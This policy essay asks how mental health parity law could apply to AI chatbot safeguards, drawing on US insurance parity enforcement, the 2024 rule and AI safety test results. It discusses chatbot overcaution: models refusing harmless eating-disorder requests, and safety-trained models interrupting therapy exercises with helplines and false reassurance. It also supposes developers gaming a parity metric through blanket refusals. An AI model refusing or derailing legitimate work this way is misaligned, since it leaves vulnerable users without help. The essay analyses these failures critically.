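The best-protected condition is the obvious reference because it shows what the developer can do, but which condition that is depends on the test. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluates chatbots in conversations about teenagers' mental health. Without an added prompt that took account of the user's age, chatbots failed in 225 of 435 cases (52%) where the suicide risk was indirect. Across all the safety criteria, also without the prompt, the failure rate was 20% to 24%, depending on whether the teenager accepted help. A regulator who relied on that test and assumed that suicide was the best-protected condition would hold the others to a very low standard.

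The regulator also cannot pick whichever condition scores best as the reference, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on all 16 conditions, and the regulator runs 100 conversations for each. By chance alone, the best condition would typically show a failure rate of about 5% and the worst about 15%. An even model would appear to fail some users three times as often as others. To avoid this, the regulator would have to name the reference category in advance or run far more conversations.

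Using the best-protected condition as the benchmark can also penalize improvement. A developer that cut its failure rate on suicide from 5% to 2% would widen the gap between suicide and every other condition, and might breach the law without having made anyone less safe. It could avoid this by leaving its suicide safeguards alone, or even weakening them. An insurer that levels down by cutting medical coverage worsens the terms of nearly all its business, whereas weaker suicide safeguards would affect only a small fraction of a chatbot's users. Lawsuits and bad publicity would deter a company from weakening those safeguards, but the ordinary commercial pressure that protected medical coverage would be much weaker.

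The *average* is less sensitive to one unusually good result. There is a precedent in American law: if a health plan caps its spending on between one-third and two-thirds of medical care, any dollar cap on mental health care must be at least as high as a weighted average of the medical caps. An average is acceptable when most of the reference category is treated decently, as medical care generally is.

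Comparing each condition with the average works badly when most conditions have poor protection. If a model fails 5% of the time on two conditions and 80% on the other fourteen, its average is about 71%. The fourteen neglected conditions are only nine points worse than that, so a regulator who allowed a ten-point margin would find no breach. The median would be 80%, so comparing against it would show no gap at all for those fourteen.

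*Physical health advice* is the closest equivalent to medical care in insurance law. It is separate from the conditions that the law would protect, and many people without a mental illness want it to be good, so a developer would have a commercial reason to maintain its quality. Physical and mental health advice also involve comparable tasks. SAFE-Teen measures whether chatbots attempt medical diagnoses and whether they attempt mental health diagnoses. When teenagers declined help or challenged a limit, failures rose by 7.3 percentage points for medical diagnosis and 11.8 for mental health diagnosis. With the added prompt, the increases were 4.5 and 9.9 points. The safeguard against diagnosis therefore weakened more under pressure when the subject was mental health, a disparity that an insurance regulator would recognise.

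The two sides would be hard to separate, though. For most users, a question about losing weight is a physical health question, but for some it is a warning sign of a mental health problem. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) noted that chatbots already tend to explain mental health problems in physical terms. A chatbot that treated a starving teenager's dizziness as a nutrition question might do well on physical health with the same answer that fails on mental health. Regulators would need rules to stop developers from classifying awkward conversations as physical, much as insurance regulators had to stop plans from redefining conditions.

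Physical health advice may not be safe enough to serve as a standard, either. APN, a mental health treatment provider, summarises a Mount Sinai study in which ChatGPT Health treated 51.6% of medical emergencies as less urgent than they were. One second-hand figure about one product is weak evidence. But if it is roughly right, a chatbot could miss half of all manic episodes and still handle mental illness as well as it handles physical illness.

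The average is the weakest of the three references, because it allows neglect wherever neglect is common. Physical health advice would be the best reference if regulators could establish that it was good, but they would first have to decide how good is good enough, and parity was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. For now, the most useful reference is a well-protected condition named in the law in advance. Suicide may deserve stronger protection than some other conditions, so a developer whose safeguards for another condition fall short of those for suicide should have to explain the gap, but the gap alone should not count as a breach.

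## Comparing safeguards that are not numbers

Once a regulator has chosen a reference category, it could compare either the work that went into each safeguard or how well it performs. US insurance regulators faced the same choice over non-numerical limits. At first they compared procedures, and in 2024 they tried to compare results as well.

### The standard for non-numerical limits

Under the regulation in the eCFR, a health plan can put a non-numerical limit on mental health care only if the "processes, strategies, evidentiary standards, or other factors" behind the limit are comparable to those it uses for medical care in the same class. The plan must also apply them no more stringently to mental health care. Both requirements cover the plan's written terms and what it does in practice.

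Suppose a plan wants patients to get its approval before they enter residential treatment for addiction. A regulator would need to ask four questions about this prior authorisation:

1. Why does the plan require approval? If the reason is that costs are rising quickly, medical care with similar cost growth should face the same scrutiny.
2. What evidence does the plan rely on? It can't count a 10% rise in costs as quick for addiction care but only a 20% rise as quick for surgery.
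3. Do the written rules ask as much of medical patients, with similar forms, deadlines and penalties?
4. Do the plan's reviewers follow those rules equally strictly for both groups?

The third question is the easiest to answer. In an example from the Department of Labor's *Health Benefits Advisor for Employers*, a plan requires prior approval for both mental health and medical care. If a patient doesn't get approval, the plan pays nothing for mental health treatment but only reduces its payment for medical treatment by 25%. This breaks the rule, though the plan would comply if it paid nothing in both cases.

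The fourth question requires evidence of what the plan does in practice. In one of the regulation's examples, a plan is in breach even though its written policy is even-handed. The policy is to follow independent clinical guidelines whenever the plan decides which drugs need approval, and the plan does so for medical drugs. But it makes patients renew their approval for buprenorphine/naloxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, every 30 days, which the guidelines don't support.

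The standard doesn't require identical limits. An earlier version let plans depart from it where "recognized clinically appropriate standards of care" justified a difference. Some insurers argued that mental illness was so different from physical illness that they could restrict all mental health care in a class but only some medical care. In 2011 the government convened a panel of clinicians, who couldn't identify any situation that needed the exception. The agencies removed it in 2013, as they explained in the Federal Register, but plans could still consider clinical standards if they did so comparably for both kinds of care.

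### Why equal procedures can give unequal results

The agencies also wrote in 2013 that "disparate results alone" don't show a breach. The Labor Department's adviser tells employers, "Do not focus on results." This position is defensible because a denial rate can't distinguish bias from other causes. A plan might deny more psychiatric requests because psychiatric hospitals send in worse paperwork, or because more of the requests are for care that patients don't need.

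But a health plan can treat every request alike and still make psychiatric care harder to get. Suppose it approves extra days in hospital only when the patient's records contain objective measurements of instability. A heart patient's records include monitor readings and blood tests, while those of a patient with severe depression contain mainly a psychiatrist's judgement. The plan uses the same form, deadline and reviewer training for both, but denies 5% of the cardiac requests and 25% of the psychiatric ones. A regulator could argue that the measurement rule isn't comparable for the two illnesses, but would have to win that argument on the plan's reasoning, because the denial rates wouldn't settle it.

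Some unequal results reveal an unequal procedure. In another of the regulation's examples, the written process lets reviewers approve a hospital stay for one, three or seven days at a time. Medical patients most commonly get seven days and psychiatric patients one. The 2013 regulations treated a very similar case as a breach, because routinely approving only one day for one group is a stricter practice, whatever the written policy says. Finding this difference requires counting the approvals, which the regulations didn't explicitly require plans to do before 2024.

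### What the 2024 rule added

The 2024 rule kept the standard for procedures and added a duty to examine results. According to the Department of Labor's summary, a plan had to collect data that could show how each limit affected access to care, such as the share of claims it denied. For limits on which clinicians could join its network, the data could include how far patients travelled, how often they went outside the network and how much the plan paid clinicians.

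If the data suggested that a limit contributed to a "material" difference in access, the difference counted as a strong indicator of a breach. The plan then had to take reasonable action and document it. The plan in the hospital-stay example complies because it updates its criteria from newer medical guidelines and begins to approve psychiatric stays for similar periods. A plan does not comply if it declares that no relevant data exist without explaining why.

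The rule set no figure for a material difference. Whether a difference was material depended on its size, the quality of the data, whether it recurred and what had caused it. Differences that came from independent clinical standards or carefully limited measures against fraud didn't count. The rule also barred plans from using biased sources to design limits. In one example, a plan lets patients skip a cheaper drug if delay could have severe *or* irreversible consequences, but for psychiatric drugs the consequences must be severe *and* irreversible. Taking that distinction from an outside organisation did not excuse the plan.

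The rule required plans to provide "meaningful benefits", which meant covering a standard treatment for each condition, such as nutrition counselling for eating disorders. This requirement is closer to a minimum standard than to a comparison of results, because a plan that covered only the diagnosis would fail even if its procedures were flawless and its statistics impressive.

The final version was less strict than the agencies' 2023 proposal, which would have extended the two-thirds test for copayments to non-numerical limits. According to Winston & Strawn's *Departments Release Final Mental Health Parity Rules* (2024), the agencies also dropped language that would have made a material difference in network data an automatic violation.

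### The lawsuit and the retreat

The ERISA Industry Committee (ERIC), which represents large employers, sued on 17 January 2025. It argued that the rule far exceeded what Congress had authorised, was arbitrary, and violated the constitutional right to due process. It called the new standard "completely unworkable". The results requirement was central to the dispute. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *What Constitutes Parity?*, ERIC argued that earlier parity law had never required plans to assess whether a term that applied to both kinds of care had a disparate impact on one of them.

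No court has decided whether that is right. On 15 May 2025, the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury said they wouldn't enforce the new parts of the rule until 18 months after a final decision in the case. The 2008 Act and the 2013 regulations stayed in force, as did the duty to write a comparative analysis. The departments also encouraged states to take a similar approach.

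The data requirements were due to apply to plan years starting in 2026 or later, and federal regulators suspended them before any plan had to comply. There is therefore no record of how well a results test works in mental health parity.

On 30 March 2026 the departments told the court that they would not defend the rule. According to the law firm AGG's *DOL Signals Continued MHPAEA Enforcement Amid Rulemaking Reset*, they promised to propose a replacement by 31 December that would significantly revise the parts ERIC had challenged. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Calls for Mental Health Parity Protection* called the decision a step away from true enforcement.

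The replacement did not appear to be out by early December. In mid-October, *Mental health parity enforcement is live* (Rosanes, 2026) still described it as forthcoming. NABH (2026), an association of treatment providers, posted a page called "NABH and Coalition Comment on MHPAEA Proposed Rule" on 30 November, but the comments are undated and may well concern the 2023 proposal.

In September 2026 the Labor Department published a list of warning signs for plans to look for. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus* summarises the list, which includes slower approvals and shorter approval periods for psychiatric care, and staff who process psychiatric requests by hand while software approves medical ones. The department also recommends that plans compare waiting times and out-of-network use. Lawyers whom Rosanes cites say that none of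 these signs is automatically a breach. The department is now, in effect, advising plans to collect much of the information about results that the 2024 rule would have required.

### Who is responsible for a gap

Employers have a serious objection to results tests, because a plan can be blamed for a shortage of clinicians it didn't cause. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump administration takes on mental health parity*, reports that 154 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals, and that many therapists don't accept insurance. If a county has 40 surgeons and two psychiatrists, patients will wait longer for a psychiatrist under any plan, however fair its procedures. ERIC had urged the government to work on the shortage instead, and to train family doctors in mental health care.

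The final text of the rule partly answers this. A plan could explain what caused its figures, and had to act only where its own limits contributed to the gap. The suggested actions, such as raising therapists' pay, offering video appointments and correcting the list of available clinicians, were also within a plan's control. Low pay is one reason therapists stay out of networks, so insurers can't attribute the shortage entirely to outside causes.

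Still, employers had reason to worry, because a plan that pays therapists more may mostly draw them from other plans, at least until more people train for the job. If every plan raised its pay, they would all spend more and many would still have a gap. "Reasonable action" might have covered a plan that still had a gap after raising pay, but under the rule employers could not be sure of that in advance.

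The insurers' own proposals suggest that they object less to being judged on results than to being penalised for bad ones. In *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System* (2026), the Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness, whose members manage mental health coverage, asks for "safe harbors", which are conditions that guarantee a plan counts as compliant. One suggested condition is meeting defined performance benchmarks. A plan that missed them could still defend its procedures. This would give plans the certainty they lacked under the 2024 rule, but patients would benefit only if the benchmarks were demanding.

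Employment law takes a middle position between ignoring unequal results and punishing them automatically. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an electricity company required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone but excluded far more Black applicants than white applicants. The US Supreme Court ruled them unlawful because the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The gap in results obliged the company to justify its requirements, but didn't prove the case by itself. The 2024 rule worked roughly this way.

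### Equal process or equal results for AI

A parity obligation for chatbots could require equal *process*. A developer would then spend as many hours testing for bipolar disorder as for suicide, consult as many clinicians, and set its classifiers to the same threshold for both. The obligation could instead require equal *results*, so that the chatbot failed about as often on one condition as on the other.

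Developers can be certain they have complied with a rule that requires equal process. Such a rule would also have caught some of the existing neglect, since a condition with no taxonomy, no tests and no expert review hasn't had the same process as suicide. But the same effort won't produce the same protection if one condition is harder to recognise. A hundred hours spent on explicit requests for suicide methods will probably achieve more than a hundred hours spent on mania. A company could also log the hours without doing much useful work.

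Identical thresholds can be just as misleading. Suppose a developer has one classifier for suicide risk and another for mania, and each gives every conversation a score. On both, harmless conversations average 0. Suicidal users average 4 on the first, while manic users average only 2 on the second because their messages are harder to tell apart from ordinary enthusiasm. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer can then equalise either the thresholds or the share of users it detects:

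| | Suicidal users detected | Manic users detected | Harmless conversations flagged for suicide | Harmless conversations flagged for mania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 for both | 84% | 16% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Threshold of 3 for suicide, 1 for mania | 84% | 84% | 0.13% | 16% |

If the developer uses the same threshold for both classifiers, it misses most manic users, but if it sets thresholds that give equal detection, it flags about one harmless conversation in six. Unless it flags everyone or nobody, it can equalise both error rates only by building a better mania classifier or making the suicide classifier worse. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro described the same problem for credit scores in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). When a score predicts less accurately for one group, requiring equal rates of both kinds of error limits accuracy for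 the other group to the same level.

The employers' objection also applies to AI developers, but less strongly. A developer doesn't control how openly users describe their symptoms or whether a good helpline exists for each condition. But it trains the model, writes the system prompt and sets the thresholds, so it controls far more of the gap than an employer that can't find psychiatrists in a rural county.

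Outsiders can also test a chatbot's results themselves, but they need the company's cooperation to learn how many hours it spent or where it set a threshold. A regulator that relied only on process would give up the evidence it could check most independently.

For AI, then, results are the better place to start. When a developer has to explain a large gap, as the employer did in *Griggs*, its explanation would include its records of testing and expert review. It would have a good defence if it had worked as hard on mania as on suicide and the remaining gap came from the difficulty of recognising mania, but no defence if it had never tested for mania.

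The idea of meaningful benefits could also apply to AI safeguards. A chatbot that shows a helpline to users who type "bipolar disorder" but never detects a manic episode resembles a health insurance plan that covers diagnosis but not treatment. Regulators could require at least one working safeguard for each named condition, even if some conditions were still better protected than others.

### Measuring refusals as well as harm

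A results test needs a definition of a bad result, and that definition should include failing to help with a harmless request as well as giving a harmful answer. Suppose a regulator tests two chatbots on eating disorders. In 500 conversations the user asks for something dangerous, and in another 500 the user asks for something harmless, such as how to support a sister in recovery.

| | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
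|---|---|---|
| Permissive chatbot | 50 (10%) | 10 (2%) |
| Strict chatbot | 0 | 450 (90%) |

If only harmful answers count, the strict chatbot is perfect, though it is useless to almost everyone who needs help with food. On this test, it does less damage overall only if one harmful answer is more than 8.8 times as bad as one wrongful refusal (440 ÷ 50). Harmless requests are much more common in ordinary use, and if one conversation in 100 were dangerous, a harmful answer would have to be about 870 times as bad. Some harmful answers are that bad, but ignoring refusals in law would mean treating every harmful answer as if it were.

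A parity requirement would make things worse for the people it is supposed to help. A developer whose safeguards are much weaker for eating disorders could close the gap within days by making its chatbot refuse to discuss food, while building a safeguard that distinguishes recovery from restriction might take months. The refusals would remove the sometimes dangerous answers, but people with eating disorders could no longer talk to the chatbot about food.

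There is little research on how refusals affect vulnerable users. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, interviewed 19 people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Most described the experience as valuable, but some had felt rejected when a safety response interrupted the conversation at a vulnerable moment. A sample this small and mostly satisfied can't show how common this is or whether anyone came to lasting harm, but it does show that a refusal can hurt the person who receives it.

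*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on therapy exercises, from tests of four models on two established treatments. In prolonged exposure, which treats post-traumatic stress, patients retell the traumatic event in detail, and the distress is part of how the treatment works. In cognitive restructuring, patients examine a distressing thought and replace it with a more balanced one. The team used 250 exposure scenarios and 146 restructuring exercises, plus 29 versions with more severe distress. Three language models scored the replies.

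All four models scored between 0.91 and 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But at the highest severity, three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. They interrupted the retelling to calm the patient, gave false reassurance, inserted crisis helplines and declined to challenge distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm. In cognitive restructuring, one model's score for completing the task fell from 92% to 71% when distress was more severe.

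BN and colleagues attribute the mistakes to safety training, and the form of the mistakes fits that explanation, since developers train models to offer comfort and crisis numbers. But these comparisons are between milder and more severe cases, so they don't isolate the effect of the training. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would provide stronger evidence. Language models also did the scoring and may share some of the habits they were judging.

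A test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded many of these interruptions as successes. Whether they were mistakes depends on the setting. A clinic that uses a chatbot for therapist-led exposure therapy needs it to continue the exercise, but a general-purpose chatbot may be right to interrupt a distressed user who is reliving an assault alone. Regulators would therefore have to define over-refusal separately for therapy products and general chatbots, with clinicians deciding for each condition when an interruption helps.

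## Documents, audits and penalties

Any parity obligation needs someone to check whether companies comply. In insurance, the check starts with the comparative analysis each plan writes of its own non-numerical limits. Since 10 February 2021, plans have had to give regulators this analysis on request.

Several regulators share enforcement. The Employee Benefits Security Administration (EBSA), part of the Labor Department, oversees about two million employer plans. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the health department, oversees about 91,000 plans for state and local government workers, along with insurers in the few states that don't enforce parity themselves. The other states supervise their own insurers.

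### One audit from request to notice

The fullest account of these audits is the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *EBSA Faced Challenges Enforcing Compliance with Mental Health Parity Laws and Requirements* (2025). The department's internal watchdog published it in February 2025, after reviewing about three and a half years of EBSA's work. An audit typically begins with a complaint or another sign of a breach, and then follows this timetable if nobody gets an extension:

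| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the comparative analysis and supporting documents | Plan | 14 |
| Check them and, if they fall short, send an insufficiency letter | EBSA | 35 |
| Supply what is missing | Plan | 14 |
| Review the reply and send an initial finding | EBSA | 51 |
| Submit a corrective plan and a new analysis | Plan | 45 |
| Review the corrective plan and negotiate | EBSA | 44 |
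| Send a final finding of non-compliance | EBSA | 28 |
| Tell every member about the breach | Plan | 7 |

That adds up to 238 days, or 338 with extensions and a second insufficiency letter.

EBSA may start with little more than a complaint, and the employer may not have much evidence either. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves but hire a company to process them, and that company knows how many requests it denied and which guidelines its reviewers used. If the plan's documents don't settle the matter, investigators have to collect the evidence through interviews, sworn testimony, data requests and subpoenas.

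Audits took much longer than the timetable allows. Plans took an average of 26 days to send their first analysis. EBSA sent insufficiency letters about 418 limits and received no response on 267 of them. For the other 151, the average response took 102 days. EBSA officials suspected that some plans were stalling because they knew they would get several chances to correct their mistakes. In cases that got that far, EBSA took an average of 393 days to decide whether to issue a final finding. The five final findings the auditors examined took 251 to 1,065 days. The 2024 rule, now unenforced, would have given plans ten business days to respond.

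Most audits that identify a breach end with a correction before any final finding. One plan with just over 3,000 members required prior authorisation for many outpatient mental health services. EBSA cited the plan because its comparative analysis left out reasoning that the statute requires, and the plan dropped the requirement for several services. The company that ran the plan's benefits then made the same change for 144 plans, which covered more than 790,000 people.

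If a plan refuses to correct a breach, it must notify its members, and EBSA names it in the annual report to Congress. The formal process then ends even if the breach continues, though EBSA can keep pursuing the plan.

### The record in the reports to Congress

In the first round of audits, no plan or insurer submitted an adequate analysis on its first attempt. The Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury's *2024 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2025) lists this as the finding in both January 2022 and July 2023. As of July 2025, CMS had still not received an adequate initial submission, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Mental health parity compliance continues to challenge employer health plans* (2026).

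The plans may all have failed because they hadn't done the work or because they didn't understand what was required, and there is evidence for both. EBSA officials said plans were unprepared and had to be asked repeatedly for basic information. But employers and other groups told the inspector general that they needed clearer guidance, including worked examples of a good analysis. EBSA also reports that plans corrected many deficiencies after it asked more specific questions, so some evidently had the information but didn't know to include it.

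The latest report covers the two years from August 2023 to July 2025:

| | EBSA | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Letters requesting analyses | 42 | 43 |
| Limits those letters covered | 77 | 43 |
| Insufficiency letters | 14 | 62 |
| Initial findings of a breach | 25 | 9 |
| Final findings of a breach | 5 | 10 |

CMS sent more than four times as many insufficiency letters as EBSA, although it oversees fewer than a twentieth as many plans. EBSA had sent 45 in the previous year alone. Crowell & Moring's *Tri-Agencies Release Fourth Mental Health Parity Report to Congress* (2026) suggests that the Labor Department has become less active. EBSA says many plans removed a limit before it had to rule on their paperwork, and both explanations could be true.

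Counting letters also understates what EBSA achieved. According to the report, as quoted by BenefitsLink (2026), EBSA's work in those two years led to corrections that affected more than 18 million people in over 39,000 plans. That is about 2% of the plans EBSA oversees but roughly 13% of the people in them. The corrections reached so many people because one large benefits company can change the terms for all its clients at once.

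But those 18 million are people whose coverage changed, and far fewer of them needed the treatment in question. When one plan with more than 2,500 members dropped an unlawful exclusion of autism therapy, it re-examined 1,100 denied claims, all from just seven people, and paid out $256,365. The correction mattered enormously to those families, but a count of members doesn't show how many such families there were.

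### Why plans had little to fear

EBSA had 326 frontline staff in 2024, down from 404 in 2018, while the number of health plans under the parity law grew from 1.8 million to 2.0 million. That is about 6,200 health plans per person, and the same staff also police retirement plans. Temporary funding from Congress paid for 117 of the 326 jobs. That funding ended in December 2024, according to the latest report, as cited by Crowell & Moring.

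Of EBSA's 42 request letters, 30 went to plans and the rest to insurers. If EBSA had chosen plans at random, each would have had about a one in 135,000 chance of getting a letter in any year. Even if every plan that got a letter and had no analysis ready were fined $1 million, the expected cost of not having one would be only about $7 a year. EBSA doesn't choose at random, and a large plan with many complaints runs a much higher risk. But for an ordinary employer, paying a consultant to write a thorough analysis in advance makes little financial sense.

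The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that EBSA can't impose civil penalties for parity breaches or enforce the parity law directly against insurers and the companies that process claims.

The inspector general illustrates the second problem with a case that began in January 2020. A claims processor was automatically denying claims for drug tests, but only if the patient had an addiction diagnosis. It corrected this for the one plan that EBSA had investigated but refused to do so for its other 30 clients, saying that plans were responsible for their own compliance. Most of those plans didn't know about the practice. EBSA had to request an analysis from all 30 to get them to put pressure on the processor. The plans' 170,000 members waited while over 20 investigators spent 33 months and more than 2,100 hours on the case.

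The federal government does have one severe penalty. The Treasury can tax an employer $100 a day for each person a breach affects, so a breach that affected 1,000 people for a year could cost $36.5 million, although the tax code limits the bill for honest mistakes. EBSA has never referred a parity case to the Treasury. The tax isn't a very credible threat, because it is so harsh and would fall on the employer even when a contractor was to blame. An employer facing a bill that large might stop covering mental health care altogether, which the 2008 Act allows.

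EBSA also did not use its other powers. It had not formally referred any case over non-numerical limits for litigation since the 2021 law. Another law requires a follow-up audit after a plan commits five violations, but no closed case had more than three. EBSA counts violations only when it closes an investigation, and it usually keeps investigations open until the plan has corrected everything.

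EBSA defended its preference for negotiation in its reply, which the inspector general published with the audit. It said that government lawyers work on these cases from the beginning and that corrections between February 2021 and July 2024 had improved coverage for more than 22 million people. One mother had taken out a second mortgage to pay for her daughter's residential treatment. After an EBSA adviser followed up for nine months, her plan sent her $203,750, whereas a fine would have gone to the government.

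That justifies putting repayment first, but penalties are still needed. A plan that risks only having to pay what it already owed loses little by waiting to be caught. EBSA seems to accept this, since it agreed in January 2025 to keep asking Congress for the power to fine plans and to act against their contractors. But the next report to Congress, the first under the Trump administration, contained no such request. A House Republican, Tom Kean Jr., has since introduced a bill that would give the Labor Department clearer authority over insurers and more money for enforcement, according to Becker's Behavioral Health.

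Federal enforcement can still be expensive for a company. Kaiser, one of the country's largest health insurers, settled a behavioral health parity suit with the Labor Department for $32 million (Hall Benefits Law, *Kaiser Settles DOL Behavioral Health Parity Suit For $32 Million*, 2026).

States can fine the insurers they license, and some have imposed large penalties. In 2023 Kaiser agreed to pay California a $50 million fine and to spend another $150 million to improve its mental health care. That case involved long waits and poor oversight as well as parity. Georgia has since fined a group of insurers more than $20 million in total for parity violations. But states generally can't regulate plans in which the employer pays the claims itself, and those plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

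### The September 2026 bulletin

On 8 September 2026 EBSA told its investigators to concentrate on three kinds of limit, which Rosanes describes:

- *Exclusions*: a plan refuses to cover a whole type of mental health treatment while covering similar treatment for physical illness.
- *Reviews of medical need*: a plan checks before, during or after treatment whether the patient needs it.
- *Networks*: a plan sets rules for admitting clinicians and decides what to pay them.

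EBSA may still investigate other limits, especially after complaints, and plans must still write comparative analyses. The bulletin is an internal memo, so neither a patient nor a plan can enforce it in court.

With so few staff, EBSA has to set priorities, and these are sensible. An investigator can find a blanket exclusion in the plan's terms without subpoenas. When EBSA persuaded one insurer to drop its exclusion of residential mental health treatment, the change affected 382 plans and more than 1.4 million people. But the people who run plans have also learned which limits are less likely to attract attention.

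Employers object that they still don't know what counts as compliance. The Business Group on Health, which represents large employers, sees "significant gaps in the guidance", according to Bettelheim. Rosanes cites lawyers who point out that a plan can respond to every warning sign on EBSA's list and still lose a private lawsuit. The Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness called the bulletin helpful, but it wants plans to be able to appeal significant findings before regulators take substantial action.

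Clinicians are worried about weaker enforcement. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) had already urged the departments in December to move "away from paper attestations to proof of compliance" and to require plans to collect data on how their limits work in practice. The bulletin's accompanying guidance recommends some of that monitoring but doesn't require it. The association also asked the departments to tell plans clearly what proof they would accept. Employers want something similar, and the two sides disagree mainly about how demanding the proof should be.

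### What a chatbot regulator could see

California's SB 243 also relies on documents from the companies it regulates. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. They must describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide in harmful ways. The office will publish the data. An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

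A count of referrals is a poor measure of protection. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 suicidal users in a year, and both operators report 10,000 referrals to a helpline. The first chatbot referred 9,000 of its suicidal users and 1,000 people who didn't need the helpline. The second referred only 2,000 of its suicidal users and 8,000 people who didn't need it.

The count also can't support a parity obligation, because the law requires no figures for any other condition. Adam's Law comes closer by requiring a summary of evaluations for each covered harm. But the company under scrutiny writes that summary itself, as it would a comparative analysis.

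A chatbot regulator could start by testing the chatbot without warning the developer, as outside researchers already do, and would have evidence of any gap before it first wrote to the company. EBSA has to start with the company's documents. It often spends months establishing whether a document is complete, and its officials told the inspector general that an incomplete analysis doesn't necessarily mean that patients have less access to care.

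Independent researchers are in a weaker position than a regulator would be, because a developer can close their accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use discourage safety research, and asked developers to promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith.

Some facts are visible only to the developer. A test might find, for example, that a chatbot fails to recognize 60% of simulated manic users. The developer may never have built a classifier for mania, may have raised its threshold after thousands of false alarms, or may have recently switched it off by mistake. An outsider would see the same transcripts in all three cases, but the first looks like neglect, the second may be a defensible choice and the third needs a quick repair. The developer's records would show which explanation is correct,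 how many real users are at risk from each condition, and how often the chatbot's safeguards flag harmless conversations.

Chatbot regulation could easily repeat EBSA's problem with contractors. SB 243 puts its duties on the operator, which may have built its app on another company's model. If 30 apps used the same model and it gave dangerous advice about fasting, a regulator with power only over operators would have to pursue all 30. Some of those operators might know as little about the fault as the health plans knew about the drug tests. This matters less for ChatGPT or Claude, because the operator is also the developer.

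Slow audits are a bigger problem for chatbots than for insurance. A health plan usually keeps its terms for a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and published its system card for Fable 5.1 in September. If an audit of Fable 5 had begun at its release and taken 393 days, EBSA's average, it would end in July 2027, when few people might still be using the model.

Regulators could instead repeat a standard test at each release. To reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, they would need about 435 conversations per condition with each version, or nearly 7,000 per version for 16 conditions. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each condition. Software can run that many conversations in about a day, but clinicians can't grade them that fast, so regulators would have to rely on a scoring model and have clinicians check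 a sample.

Testing every release would still miss some changes, since a developer can rewrite a system prompt or move a classifier's threshold without announcing a new version. The regulator would also need to run unannounced tests and keep dated transcripts. The developer would have to preserve each model with its prompts and settings, because otherwise nobody could rerun a disputed test after the product changed.

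## How parity rules were evaded

Even a regulator with enough staff can enforce only the rules it has, and health plans have often met a parity rule without giving patients much more care. Some of this was misconduct, and some was lawful because the rule covered one restriction but not others. Some plans also fell short partly for reasons outside their control, such as therapists who don't accept insurance. Penalties can deter misconduct, but they don't close gaps in the rule or relieve a shortage of therapists.

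### Tighter limits on visits and hospital days

The 1996 Act barred lower dollar limits for mental health care but let plans keep or add stricter limits on visits and hospital days. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), later surveyed 1,656 employers with more than 50 workers about how they had responded (*Mental Health Parity Act*, 2000). Nearly all were in states whose own laws went no further than the federal one, and about half replied.

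By December 1999, 86% of these employers had equal dollar limits, up from about 55% in 1996. But 87% of the plans that complied restricted mental health care more than medical care in at least one other way. A typical plan covered 20 outpatient visits and 30 hospital days a year for mental illness, with no such limits for physical illness. Where plans charged patients a percentage of the bill, it was usually 50% for a therapy visit and 20% for a medical one.

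Limits like these could make equal dollar limits almost worthless. Suppose a therapy visit cost $100. A plan that paid half the cost of 20 visits a year would spend at most $1,000 annually on a patient's therapy, so the patient would need 50 years to reach a $50,000 lifetime limit. Removing that limit would help only people who needed hospital care or other expensive treatment.

Many plans had these restrictions before the Act, so the 87% figure doesn't show that employers were reacting to it. A comparison of employers that had newly equalised their dollar limits with those that had left them unchanged is more informative. The table shows the share that had tightened each restriction since 1996:

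| Change to mental health coverage | Newly compliant employers | Other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Any tighter restriction | 65% | 26% |
| Fewer office visits | 51% | 11% |
| Fewer hospital days | 36% | 11% |
| Higher cap on patients' yearly costs | 18% | 7% |

GAO took this as a sign that many employers were offsetting the more generous dollar limits. The comparison isn't conclusive, because employers that had set low dollar limits before 1996 were probably more eager to save money on mental health and might have tightened their plans anyway. Still, the difference in visit limits is very large. Employers also had little cost to offset, since the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the Act would raise claims costs by 0.16%.

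All of this was legal until Congress passed the 2008 Act, and separate visit limits largely disappeared within a few years. Some employers then turned to restrictions that are harder to see. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's 2010 survey of employers, 31% of firms with more than 50 workers had changed their mental health benefits because of the Act. Two-thirds of those firms had removed limits, but 16% had increased utilisation management (checks on whether patients need the care they ask for).

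Henry Harbin, a psychiatrist who advises a mental health foundation, told the insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2024) that numerical limits had improved partly because they are transparent. He pointed out that a plan can still spend less by reviewing requests more strictly, paying clinicians poorly or excluding certain services. But closer management doesn't always reduce care. GAO cites a study of eight large employers that managed mental health care closely, removed most limits and saw more people use it.

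AI developers could similarly improve whatever a regulator measures and neglect the rest. GPT-5's handling of suicide and of eating disorders differed mainly in how often it encouraged users to pursue the topic, so a law that counted only harmful answers would miss most of the gap. That gap arose without any parity obligation, so it is only a prediction that developers would exploit such a law.

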